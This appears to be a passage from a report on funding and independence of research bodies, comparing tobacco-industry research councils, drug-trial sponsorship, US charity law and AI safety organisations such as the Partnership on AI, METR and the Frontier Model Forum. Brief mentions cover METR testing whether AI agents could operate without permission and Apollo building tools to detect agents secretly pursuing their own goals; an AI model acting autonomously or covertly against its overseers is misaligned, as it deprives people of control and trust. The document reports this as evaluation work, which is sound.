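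The council looked respectable because a board of outside scientists reviewed applications and awarded grants, many to researchers at leading universities, who usually published their findings. Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine, argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the companies controlled the research mainly by choosing its subject. Much of the money went to the basic biology of cancer, which was worth studying but unlikely to settle whether smoking caused the disease. Meanwhile, the council's spokesmen told the public that scientists needed more research before they could reach a conclusion. Honest research on cell biology could help them make that claim even if it never mentioned cigarettes.

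The companies' lawyers ran a second programme, called "special projects", which bypassed the scientific board. In *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (1995), Lisa Bero and colleagues used leaked company documents to show how the lawyers chose projects that might help in court or in hearings on regulation.

Some researchers did get results that threatened the industry. In the early 1970s the council paid the pathologist Freddy Homburger to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke, and some developed cancer of the larynx. He later testified that the council had replaced his grant with a contract that gave it control over publication, and that its representatives had pressed him not to call the growths cancer. Such a request would have been pointless at HEI, which has a duty to publish.

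The council closed after the tobacco companies' 1998 legal settlements. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking and that the council had been part of the scheme.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had better rules and a much more credible founder. Derek Yach had led the World Health Organization's work on the tobacco treaty that most countries have now joined. In September 2017 he announced the foundation, which aimed to speed up the end of smoking. Philip Morris International, the maker of Marlboro outside the United States, promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation said it would set its own research agenda, own its data and let grantees publish freely.

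After two weeks, the World Health Organization said that it would not work with the foundation and urged governments and the public health community not to either. The treaty that Yach had helped create requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Philip Morris was still selling cigarettes and had recently fought Uruguay's and Australia's packaging rules before international tribunals. It was also selling a heated tobacco device, and one of the foundation's aims was to study less harmful products for smokers to switch to. Even entirely honest research could therefore have helped Philip Morris market its newest product.

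Early in 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian public health schools said they would refuse the foundation's money. Yvette van der Eijk, Bero and Ruth Malone studied the foundation's founding documents in a 2019 paper in *Tobacco Control* and argued that it couldn't count as independent. Philip Morris later cut its pledge by about half, then made a last payment of $122.5 million in 2023. The foundation changed its name and stopped taking tobacco money.

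Because of the boycott, even if the foundation had funded sound research on how to help smokers quit, many good scientists would have refused to take part and few health officials would have read the results. The World Health Organization presumably preferred this to letting the industry buy respectability a second time. Although it judged the donor rather than any research, it was probably right, given what the first attempt had done.

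### Does funding change what studies find?

Medicine has the best evidence on the general question. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, is an updated review for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research. It combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

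| Outcome | Company-funded compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |

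The first row suggests that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of 100 company-funded ones would. The last row is too uncertain to support any conclusion because it is based on only four papers.

Company studies did about as well as others on most standard quality checks, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The reviewers didn't find sloppy or dishonest research that would explain the more favourable results. They concluded that sponsorship "leads to" such results, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because nobody assigned funding to the studies at random. Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

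Other research suggests that this innocent explanation is probably not the whole story. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a 2006 paper by Stephan Heres and colleagues, reviewed trials that compared one antipsychotic drug with another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials. The drugs can't all be better than each other, but a sponsor can get this result without falsifying anything, for instance by giving the rival drug at an unhelpful dose.

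A company can also decide which trials people hear about. Erick Turner and colleagues' *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

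### Company money in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. It examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding could be traced had received money from a large technology company. The study is now mostly of historical interest. It covered four elite departments and counted a professor who had received one small grant years earlier the same as one whose whole laboratory depended on a company. It also didn't test whether the money had changed anyone's conclusions.

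*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), by Max Gnewuch, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. This is compatible with the Abdallas' much higher figure, which counts people rather than papers, since a professor may write dozens of papers and need only one company grant to count as funded.

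Gnewuch and colleagues also found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another. Companies may be choosing better researchers or giving them more computing power, so the citations don't show bias. But they suggest that industry-funded work influences the field more than its share of papers implies.

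Companies can also influence academics through hiring. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A doctoral student may avoid annoying a likely employer even if that company isn't funding the research.

The closest evidence on choice of subject comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) found that about half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of those papers didn't disclose them. Papers with ties were also less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features, which the company controls. This resembles what Brandt found in tobacco research, though scientists who were already interested in other subjects may have been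 more willing to work with the companies.

Cochrane checked whether company-funded drug studies reach more favorable conclusions than independent ones, but nobody appears to have done the same for papers on the safety of AI models. That would be harder than in medicine, because no regulator has a file of unpublished AI safety tests to compare with the published ones.

### Which safeguards made the difference?

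| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Regulator and vehicle makers | Cigarette companies | One cigarette company |
| Who chose studies | Scientists whom sponsors don't approve | Scientists for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects | The foundation |
| Publication | All results | Usually free, with exceptions | Promised freedom to publish |
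| Public message | No policy positions | More research needed | Smokers should quit or switch products |

Eminent scientists and written promises of independence are not enough to make a research body credible. The Council for Tobacco Research had eminent scientists and still lacked credibility, and hardly anyone in public health believed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's written promises.

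The duty to publish has the strongest evidence behind it. The antidepressant trials show how selective publication can mislead readers, and requiring every result to be published addresses that directly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) found something similar in large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a benefit, but only 2 of 25 did after researchers had to register in advance what they would measure. Other things changed in those years, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A duty to publish also doesn't address questions that nobody funded research on.

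Letting independent scientists choose the questions should help with that, and the tobacco case shows what the lawyers gained by going around them. The evidence for a separate review committee is thinner. The idea makes sense, but HEI has always had one, so there is no period without it to compare. The ban on policy positions may matter least, since the US National Academies often recommend policies and are still widely trusted.

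The most important difference may be that HEI's funders wanted opposite things. Neither the companies nor the EPA could have steered the research without overcoming the other's opposition. Neither tobacco body had a funder who would lose if the industry got its way. But HEI also benefited from two conditions that an institution can't create through its own rules. The law already required the companies to study their emissions, so they needed results that the EPA would accept. Vehicle makers could also respond to unfavorable findings by building cleaner engines, while tobacco companies have no way to make a safe cigarette. One success and two failures are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed.

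In one respect, an AI company is more like a vehicle maker than a tobacco company, since it can often fix a model that fails a test. But AI companies are under much less legal pressure than vehicle makers to produce evidence that a sceptical regulator will accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, started a fund in 2023 that combines company and philanthropic money. A foundation that dislikes the results can stop contributing, but unlike the EPA, it can't write rules that the companies have to obey.

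## How is a neutral institution set up in law and in its own rules?

Most of the Health Effects Institute's safeguards come from its own rules, since no charity law requires it to publish unwelcome results or keep sponsors off its committees. But an institution's legal form determines who can overrule its staff and which donors can easily give to it. A founder in the United States has five main choices.

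### Five legal forms

An independent charity has no owners. Its board controls it and usually picks its own new members, so the founder can give every party a seat or keep them all out. Lawyers can incorporate one within weeks, but the IRS, the US tax agency, often takes months to recognise its tax-exempt status. Anyone can donate, but a charity that relies too heavily on one donor can lose its status as a public charity.

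A founder who can't wait may use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the project's grants and usually employs its staff. Setting this up can take a few weeks. But the sponsor is legally in charge, and the project has to find another host if the sponsor closes. The AI Safety Fund, which combines company and philanthropic money, had a similar problem when the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, an association of AI companies, has managed the money directly since then.

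In a university centre, the university employs the staff and has the final say. The university already has a payroll, lawyers and tax status, so a centre can open within months of a gift.

A trade association's member companies control it and pay it dues. It can start as soon as they agree. The *Donation Acceptance Policy* of the Rust Foundation, an association that supports a programming language, says the foundation must admit any company that meets its membership criteria or risk its nonprofit status. This requirement makes it harder for large companies to shut out a small rival. But universities and governments have good reason to see a trade association as the industry's representative, however fairly it treats its members.

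A private foundation can give to a trade association, but it must exercise "expenditure responsibility" because the association isn't a public charity. According to Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017), the foundation has to investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement with specific terms, obtain a report and give the details to the IRS. Many foundations hesitate to make such grants, especially those without professional staff.

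Governments create a treaty body, control it and provide most of its money. It may also accept private gifts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did for the fuel bank. President Eisenhower proposed that agency in December 1953 and it began in July 1957, which was fairly quick for a treaty.

| Form | Who controls it | Who can easily fund it | Rough time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent charity | Its board | Anyone, if it has enough donors | Weeks, plus months for tax recognition |
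| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | Anyone who can fund the sponsor | Weeks |
| University centre | The university | Anyone, including a single donor | Months |
| Trade association | Member companies | Its members | Weeks or months |
| Treaty body | Member governments | Governments | Years |

### A $55 million centre at Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a think tank, not a coordination institution, but it shows what a donor can do with a university centre. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the founding grant of $55 million over five years to January 2019. Georgetown announced the centre on 28 February (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Preparation must have begun earlier, because the centre already had a founding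 team that included former CIA and Department of Homeland Security officials.

Open Philanthropy thought national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority and not enough with accidents, and it hoped CSET would give them better advice. It also worried that the centre might attract regulation too early, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He left for the White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million. With the $8 million from January 2021, this brought its total to $101.9 million. By then CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff.

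Georgetown's status also let one donor pay for nearly everything. A university is a public charity because it is a school, regardless of where its money comes from, so CSET didn't have to find dozens of other donors to keep favourable tax treatment. Georgetown's conflict-of-interest policy also applies to the centre. But despite carrying the university's name, the centre remained close to its donor, Open Philanthropy, where its first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had worked.

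CSET's *Funding Policy* now lists many donors besides Open Philanthropy, which is the only one listed above $10 million. Google.org has given between $1 million and $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have given much less.

A university centre would be a more awkward home for an institution that brings universities together. The host university competes with the others for staff and grants, and the other universities might not trust it to treat them equally.

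### The public support test

To remain a public charity, an independent charity usually has to show that enough of its money comes from the public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two tests, each covering five years. A charity funded mainly by donations normally uses the test that requires at least a third of its support to come from the public or government.

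According to the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide For Public Charities*, a gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, but the whole gift counts toward that total. A husband and wife count as one donor.

Suppose a charity receives $20 million over five years, with $14 million from one private foundation and $100,000 from each of sixty unrelated donors. The foundation's gift counts toward public support only up to 2% of the total, or $400,000, while the smaller donors' $6 million counts in full. Public support is therefore $6.4 million, or 32%, just under one third.

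The charity could fix this in several ways.

| Change to the example | Total | Public support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0m | $6.40m | 32.0% |
| Four more donors give $100,000 each | $20.4m | $6.81m | 33.4% |
| The foundation gives $1m less | $19.0m | $6.38m | 33.6% |
| A government agency replaces $1m of the foundation's money | $20.0m | $7.40m | 37.0% |

If everyone else's gifts count in full, one private foundation can provide at most about 69% of the charity's total support. A charity over that limit can pass the public support test by turning down some of the foundation's money.

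Government grants count in full, and an old IRS training text indicates that grants from foreign governments may count too. Grants from other publicly supported charities usually count in full, but the 2% limit applies again if a donor gave the charity the money on the understanding that it would go to a particular recipient. It is less settled whether a recommendation from a donor-advised fund amounts to the same thing.

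This test excludes fees for work that is part of the charity's mission, such as testing a model, from both the total and the public share. The other test counts some fees but caps the amount counted from any one customer, so it would be little help to a tester with four large clients.

A charity with less than one third public support can still qualify under a fallback test if at least 10% of its support is public and it convinces the IRS that it is publicly supported in practice. Under the guide, auditors consider how far above 10% the charity is, whether it can attract more donors, and whether its board represents the public or "private interests of a limited number of donors". The example charity, at 32%, would have a good case if its board also represented the public. If the foundation had provided 95% of the money, the public share could be no more than 7%, and the charity would fail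 even with an excellent board.

The testing body in the earlier example would also fail if the four AI companies were its only donors. If they gave equally, each would count for 2%, and public support would be 8%. A body funded equally by private donors would need at least 17 of them to pass the main test. Sending the companies' money through a trade association would lower public support further, because the association counts as one donor.

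A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. This exclusion is meant for a large, unexpected gift from someone with no close tie to the charity. If the $14 million qualified, all the remaining support in the example would be public. But it probably wouldn't qualify, because under the guide, auditors ask whether the donor exercises control and whether the charity relies on such grants for its operating expenses.

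The IRS treats a new charity as a public charity for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to meet the public support test. Passing in one year also covers the next, and a charity that fails two years in a row becomes a private foundation. Other foundations would then normally have to exercise expenditure responsibility to give to it, which would make it harder to attract the donors it lacked.

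A little-used exemption also covers charities that test products for public safety. The IRS's example is an organisation that tests pleasure boats. An AI testing body might qualify, but donors generally can't deduct gifts to this kind of charity, so the exemption would suit a body funded mainly by fees.

### Lobbying and general support

US law taxes private foundations on money they spend to influence legislation. Public charities may lobby, but by default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of their activities. The IRS considers volunteers' time as well as money but sets no percentage. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) reports that most tax advisers consider 3% to 5% of a charity's activities safe. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

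Many charities can get a clearer limit on lobbying by filing a one-page form. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. The lobbying limit cannot exceed $1 million.

If the charity in the example spends $4 million a year, it can spend up to $350,000 on lobbying. Up to a quarter of that $350,000 can go to grassroots lobbying (urging the public to contact legislators). If the charity spends $450,000 on lobbying, it owes a 25% tax on the extra $100,000 (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The lobbying limit is $1 million for any charity that spends more than $17 million a year.

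A foundation that can't lobby may still support a charity that does. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation generally owes no tax on a general support grant if it hasn't earmarked the money for lobbying, even if the charity later uses it to lobby. A grant is earmarked only if there is an oral or written agreement to use it for lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024). Foundations don't need to forbid lobbying in their grant agreements, and doing so is "unnecessarily restrictive".

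Project grants are less flexible. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grant to a project can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, one foundation can safely give $800,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two could cover the whole budget by giving $500,000 each. Many funders avoid the calculation by prohibiting lobbying in project grants. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) criticises this practice for making the recipient's work harder.

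A new coordination institution can't know whether a legislature will someday consider a bill that would end its access to AI models. General support lets it respond if that happens, though it may choose not to. CSET, for example, doesn't lobby for specific actions, although its publications may assess them. Staying out of politics makes it easier to work with both parties, but it leaves others to make the case to legislators. A trade association has no comparable spending limit, so AI companies could spend as much as they wanted on lobbying through one, while a charity that tested their models would have to stop at $1 million.

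### British and Swiss alternatives

Britain has no public support test, so a charity with one donor has the same legal status as a charity with thousands. Trustees control a charity, and in England and Wales the Charity Commission supervises them. A charity may campaign for a change in the law to advance its charitable purpose, but it can't exist for a political purpose. The law sets no fixed percentage limit on its campaign spending.

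Under Swiss law, a neutral institution can be set up as an association or a foundation. Founders can create an association by adopting written articles, and its members control it, normally with one vote each. An association would suit rival parties that want to be equals. A foundation has no members, and a board manages its assets for a stated purpose under public supervision. It suits a founder who wants to make that purpose hard to change. Gavi, the vaccine body, is a Swiss foundation.

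A founder can also use more than one country's law. Manifund describes Astralis as a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation.

An institution in either country is still affected by some American rules if it wants American money. Before giving to a foreign charity, a US private foundation usually has to exercise expenditure responsibility or get a professional opinion that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity. That opinion may involve much the same support test. The extra work may partly explain why Coefficient's grants take longer to reach nonprofits outside the United States.

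### Dividing the board seats

Suppose an institution has nine directors, three from AI companies, three from universities and three from governments or public-interest groups. With simple majority voting, no sector can win by itself, but any two can outvote the third. The companies might refuse to join on those terms.

The founder could reassure them by requiring at least one vote from each sector for every major decision. But then the three company directors could together block any major decision, including the release of a damaging report. The Health Effects Institute avoids this by giving scientific decisions to committees whose members the sponsors don't choose. A board with an independent majority also makes such a veto less likely, but companies may be less willing to share secrets with a body they can't control.

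Giving each sector seats on the board has other drawbacks. More people must agree before the institution can act, and directors may put their employers first despite their legal duty to the institution. But a board that represents the public would help a US charity that had to rely on the fallback test.

### Limits on donors and company money

An institution can cap the share of its budget that comes from one donor. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, such as Good Ventures. The post supports this, especially for policy groups, because their funders affect how people see them. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having recognisably European donors. The reasoning seems sound, although Coefficient wrote the post to attract other donors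 and so had an interest in emphasising the point.

If a grantee won't take more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. A testing body with a $15 million budget would need at least $7.5 million from other donors. If it raised only $4 million from them, it could accept only $4 million from Good Ventures and would have to run on $8 million, even if Good Ventures were willing to pay the rest.

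A cap can also miss donors who follow the same advice. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. A charity could get a third of its money from Good Ventures and another third from those donors, and still lose most of its income if Coefficient stopped recommending it. A cap on money recommended by one adviser would deal with this, but it would make fundraising even harder.

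Some organisations refuse all money from certain sources. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has still grown, raising more than $60 million in 2026 by August.

METR takes government money but has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

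The stricter rule has become expensive because it excludes METR from the billions that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity. Barnes said limited funding also makes it harder for METR to match the pay of the AI companies it competes with for researchers. Refusing company money still leaves other ties to the industry, such as donations from people who own shares in AI companies.

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research and evaluations. It would otherwise have to pay for a great deal of computing, but a company can withdraw the free access it provides.

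Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite position in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It won't accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. FAR AI also charges companies, "to avoid subsidizing private actors", according to *We are committed to transparency*.

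A charity that tests a rich company's products for free is using donors' money to do work the company could afford. But a company that pays for testing can choose another tester next time, so Apollo still has an incentive to keep clients happy even though it bans payment by results. The same incentive contributed to the trouble at Arthur Andersen. METR's approach protects it better against financial pressure, while Apollo's makes it less dependent on donors.

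### Reserves

An institution that saves part of its income has time to look for another donor if one leaves. In the support-test example, the foundation provides an average of $2.8 million a year. If the charity saved a tenth of its $4 million annual income, it would take seven years to save enough to replace the foundation's money for one year.

While building a reserve, the charity would do less work, and donors might wonder why it needed more money with so much already saved. It usually can't put a grant restricted to a project into the reserve, so building one is another use for general support. Interest on the reserve also makes the public support test slightly harder to pass, because it counts toward total support but not public support.

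An institution can't rely on announced grants in place of savings, because a funder may withdraw them before paying. On 3 October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the unpaid part of a grant recommendation it had published three days earlier, because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

### Recusal and the right to publish

Recusal means keeping people out of decisions in which they have a personal interest. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation of that company. CSET records employees' outside interests in an internal register, which it reviews regularly and when a new project starts. It may then remove someone from a project or disclose the interest in the report.

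Recusal is easy for a large organisation but can be hard on a small one. Someone who has just left an AI company may know more about its systems than anyone else on the team, and may also own its shares. Recusal also can't solve a conflict that affects the whole organisation, such as needing the company's permission to enter the building.

That need for access affects what testers can publish. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* acknowledges that METR had no right to disclose its findings. FAR AI often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models either. However, it refuses any agreement that would limit its freedom to comment on publicly available models, as *We are committed to transparency* explains.

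METR got better terms in early 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies shared private information and could redact what METR published about it. They saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the remaining weaknesses. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also leave without the public knowing.

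Although METR had refused the companies' money, it admits that its need for good relationships with them influenced these terms. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

A stricter agreement could name the participants at the start and require the tester to report any withdrawal. Readers would then know if a company had left partway through, but not whether it left because of a bad result. Fewer companies would probably agree to these terms, and METR had no legal power to make them take part.

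## Which bodies now bring AI companies and scientists together, and who pays for them?

AI companies that limit what testers can see have been more willing to join bodies that require less of them. Companies started two of these: the Partnership on AI, which writes guidance with campaigners and academics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that set up a small research fund. Academics started two others: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a membership society with a yearly conference. None of the four can force a company to give access, so they all depend on persuasion.

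### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple and six directors from outside the founding companies joined the board in January 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board for Partnership* (2017). One of the six was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. He now runs Anthropic, which the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) does not list among its more than 100 partners.

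Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve the overall research plan but don't decide what a project finds or recommends. The companies' main contributions are for general support, so a company can't use them to buy a study it wants.

These rules are weaker than the Health Effects Institute's. At the Partnership, companies fill half of the board that approves the research plan, so they could influence the choice of subjects, as the tobacco companies did. A possible sign of this is that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies four years after several of the largest founded it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). But it had started a project on sharing wealth and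 power more widely, so it didn't avoid the subject entirely.

The promise about general support also covers only "primary" corporate funding. In December 2024, Partnership on AI and Microsoft announced a fund for a new group of AI experts, and this money appears to be earmarked.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired Partnership on AI's board for at least its first seven years, and Jerremy Holland of Apple held the post until 2026. Partnership on AI announced that Holland's successor is Jatin Aythora, who runs research and development at the BBC.

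The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show how the money has come and gone.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5m | $0.8m | $6.6m |
| 2018 | $10.2m | $3.0m | $13.9m |
| 2019 | $6.1m | $7.2m | $12.8m |
| 2020 | $7.7m | $8.5m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | $6.0m | $8.5m | $9.6m |
| 2022 | $6.6m | $8.0m | $8.1m |
| 2023 | $6.5m | $8.0m | $6.6m |
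| 2024 | $9.0m | $8.4m | $7.2m |

The Partnership took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million, partly because it had no executive director until October 2017. It then ran deficits for five straight years, which used up $7.3 million, just over half of what it had saved. The deficits may look worse than they were because the founders gave multi-year grants, which US charities usually record as income when the donor promises them, even if they spend the money years later.

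Companies supplied 53% of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, or about $4.8 million if revenue stayed near its 2024 level. Philanthropy supplied the other 47%. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, the foundations' $500 million initiative, which is slightly less than the Partnership earned from renting out property in 2024.

Foundations now have much the same double role as the companies. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network all helped found Humanity AI, which is funding Partnership on AI, and all four are also partners of Partnership on AI. A leader from the Ford Foundation has also been appointed to its board. An even balance between companies and foundations makes it harder for either to dominate, but people in neither group might reasonably ask who represents them.

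### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped to influence how companies behaved, but didn't find that the Partnership had changed their attitudes or got them to consult rights groups regularly.

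Access Now also objected to what the Partnership published. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technology that allows mass surveillance, but the Partnership had produced an educational guide to facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use it. The members had little chance of reaching consensus, because they included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans.

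Terah Lyons, the executive director, told VentureBeat that the Partnership had only been running programmes for two years and needed more time to change an industry. She said the Partnership decided case by case whether taking a stance would do any good. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). She also said some companies had changed how they dealt with fairness, but wouldn't name them.

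Lyons' request for patience was fair in 2020, but her evidence was weak. A company can enter a contest without changing its products, and outsiders couldn't check the claims about unnamed companies. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had worked on a policy paper, so readers couldn't tell whether a company had helped soften a recommendation about its own business.

The disagreement over the ban was probably impossible to resolve, because a body that works by consensus can't easily call for a ban on something its members sell. The body opposed using algorithms to help decide which defendants to hold before trial, but this was probably a much less important market for its founders. Access Now had good reason to leave if it mainly wanted a ban, though staying might have made sense for a group with smaller aims.

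The ACLU, which also wanted bans, was still a partner in 2025. Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but aren't on the 2025 list. They may have left for different reasons or let their membership lapse, but a body that says it speaks with civil society has lost several of the best-known human rights organisations.

### What the Partnership has produced since

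The Partnership's most developed project is probably its framework for making and labelling synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. Eighteen supporting organisations, including Google, have written case studies about applying the framework. These are better evidence than Lyons had in 2020, because the organisations are named and describe particular decisions. But they chose what to report about themselves, and a company is unlikely to volunteer a case in which it ignored the guidance.

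In November 2020 the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It has also studied how companies document their most general AI models after release, in a report that the US standards agency, NIST, has cited, and it contributed to the European Union's code of practice for such models. NIST's citation means that officials read the report, but it doesn't show that the report changed any rule.

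By 2025 the Partnership's subjects included workers, discrimination, AI in ordinary businesses and human relationships. It has a head of AI safety, but it covers much more than the severe risks that most funders on Manifund's list care about. Its breadth probably makes it easier to recruit members such as Mastercard and the BBC. A donor who mainly wanted rival frontier companies to agree on safety rules would also be paying for a lot of other work.

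### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It is narrower than the Partnership and does not try to give outsiders half the seats. Its members compare safety practices and, with the Forum's help, share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum also publishes technical reports. One of its first products was a common definition of red teaming, which means trying to make a system do something harmful.

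The Frontier Model Forum created the AI Safety Fund so that researchers outside the companies could study the same problems. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial funding at more than $10 million, from the four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum didn't say how much each gave.

The fund also benefited the companies, which had recently promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The philanthropists were therefore helping to pay for something the companies had already said they would do. They may have thought the companies alone would pay for too little of it, or that outside money would make the research more credible.

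The Meridian Institute, which the companies didn't control, ran the fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the institute as an independent administrator. A committee of outside scientists, company experts and people with grantmaking experience advised it on which projects deserved money.

On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian's pipeline of work was shrinking, and it blamed a "financial crisis" partly on US policy changes that affected nonprofit funding. Neither problem had an obvious connection to AI.

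### What changed when the Forum took over

The AI Safety Fund justified the move by the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers", which would help it match research to new safety priorities. This connection is useful because company staff know which tests they lack, and a researcher who can talk to them may waste less time on a problem they have already solved. But the Forum's closeness to the companies was also the reason for having Meridian manage the fund. After the transfer, an association of the companies managed money for research on the companies' own products, including money from philanthropists.

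The fund lost independence in how it was run, even if every later grant was sensible. There is no evidence that the Forum has turned down a project because it might embarrass a member. The second round of grants is a poor test of whether it would, because Meridian was still in charge when the call for proposals closed in January 2025, and the Forum didn't say who had chosen the winners when it announced them that December.

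According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund picked 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, an average of at least about $455,000 each. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. A project at the California Institute of Technology uses AI to detect dangerous proteins that imitate others. Apollo Research is building software to catch AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own.

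The grant to Apollo may not break the group's rule against separate grants from organisations it evaluates, because the money came from a pooled fund. But OpenAI paid into that fund and belongs to the association that now runs it, which makes the rule harder to apply. Most readers would have seen a problem if OpenAI had given Apollo the same sum directly.

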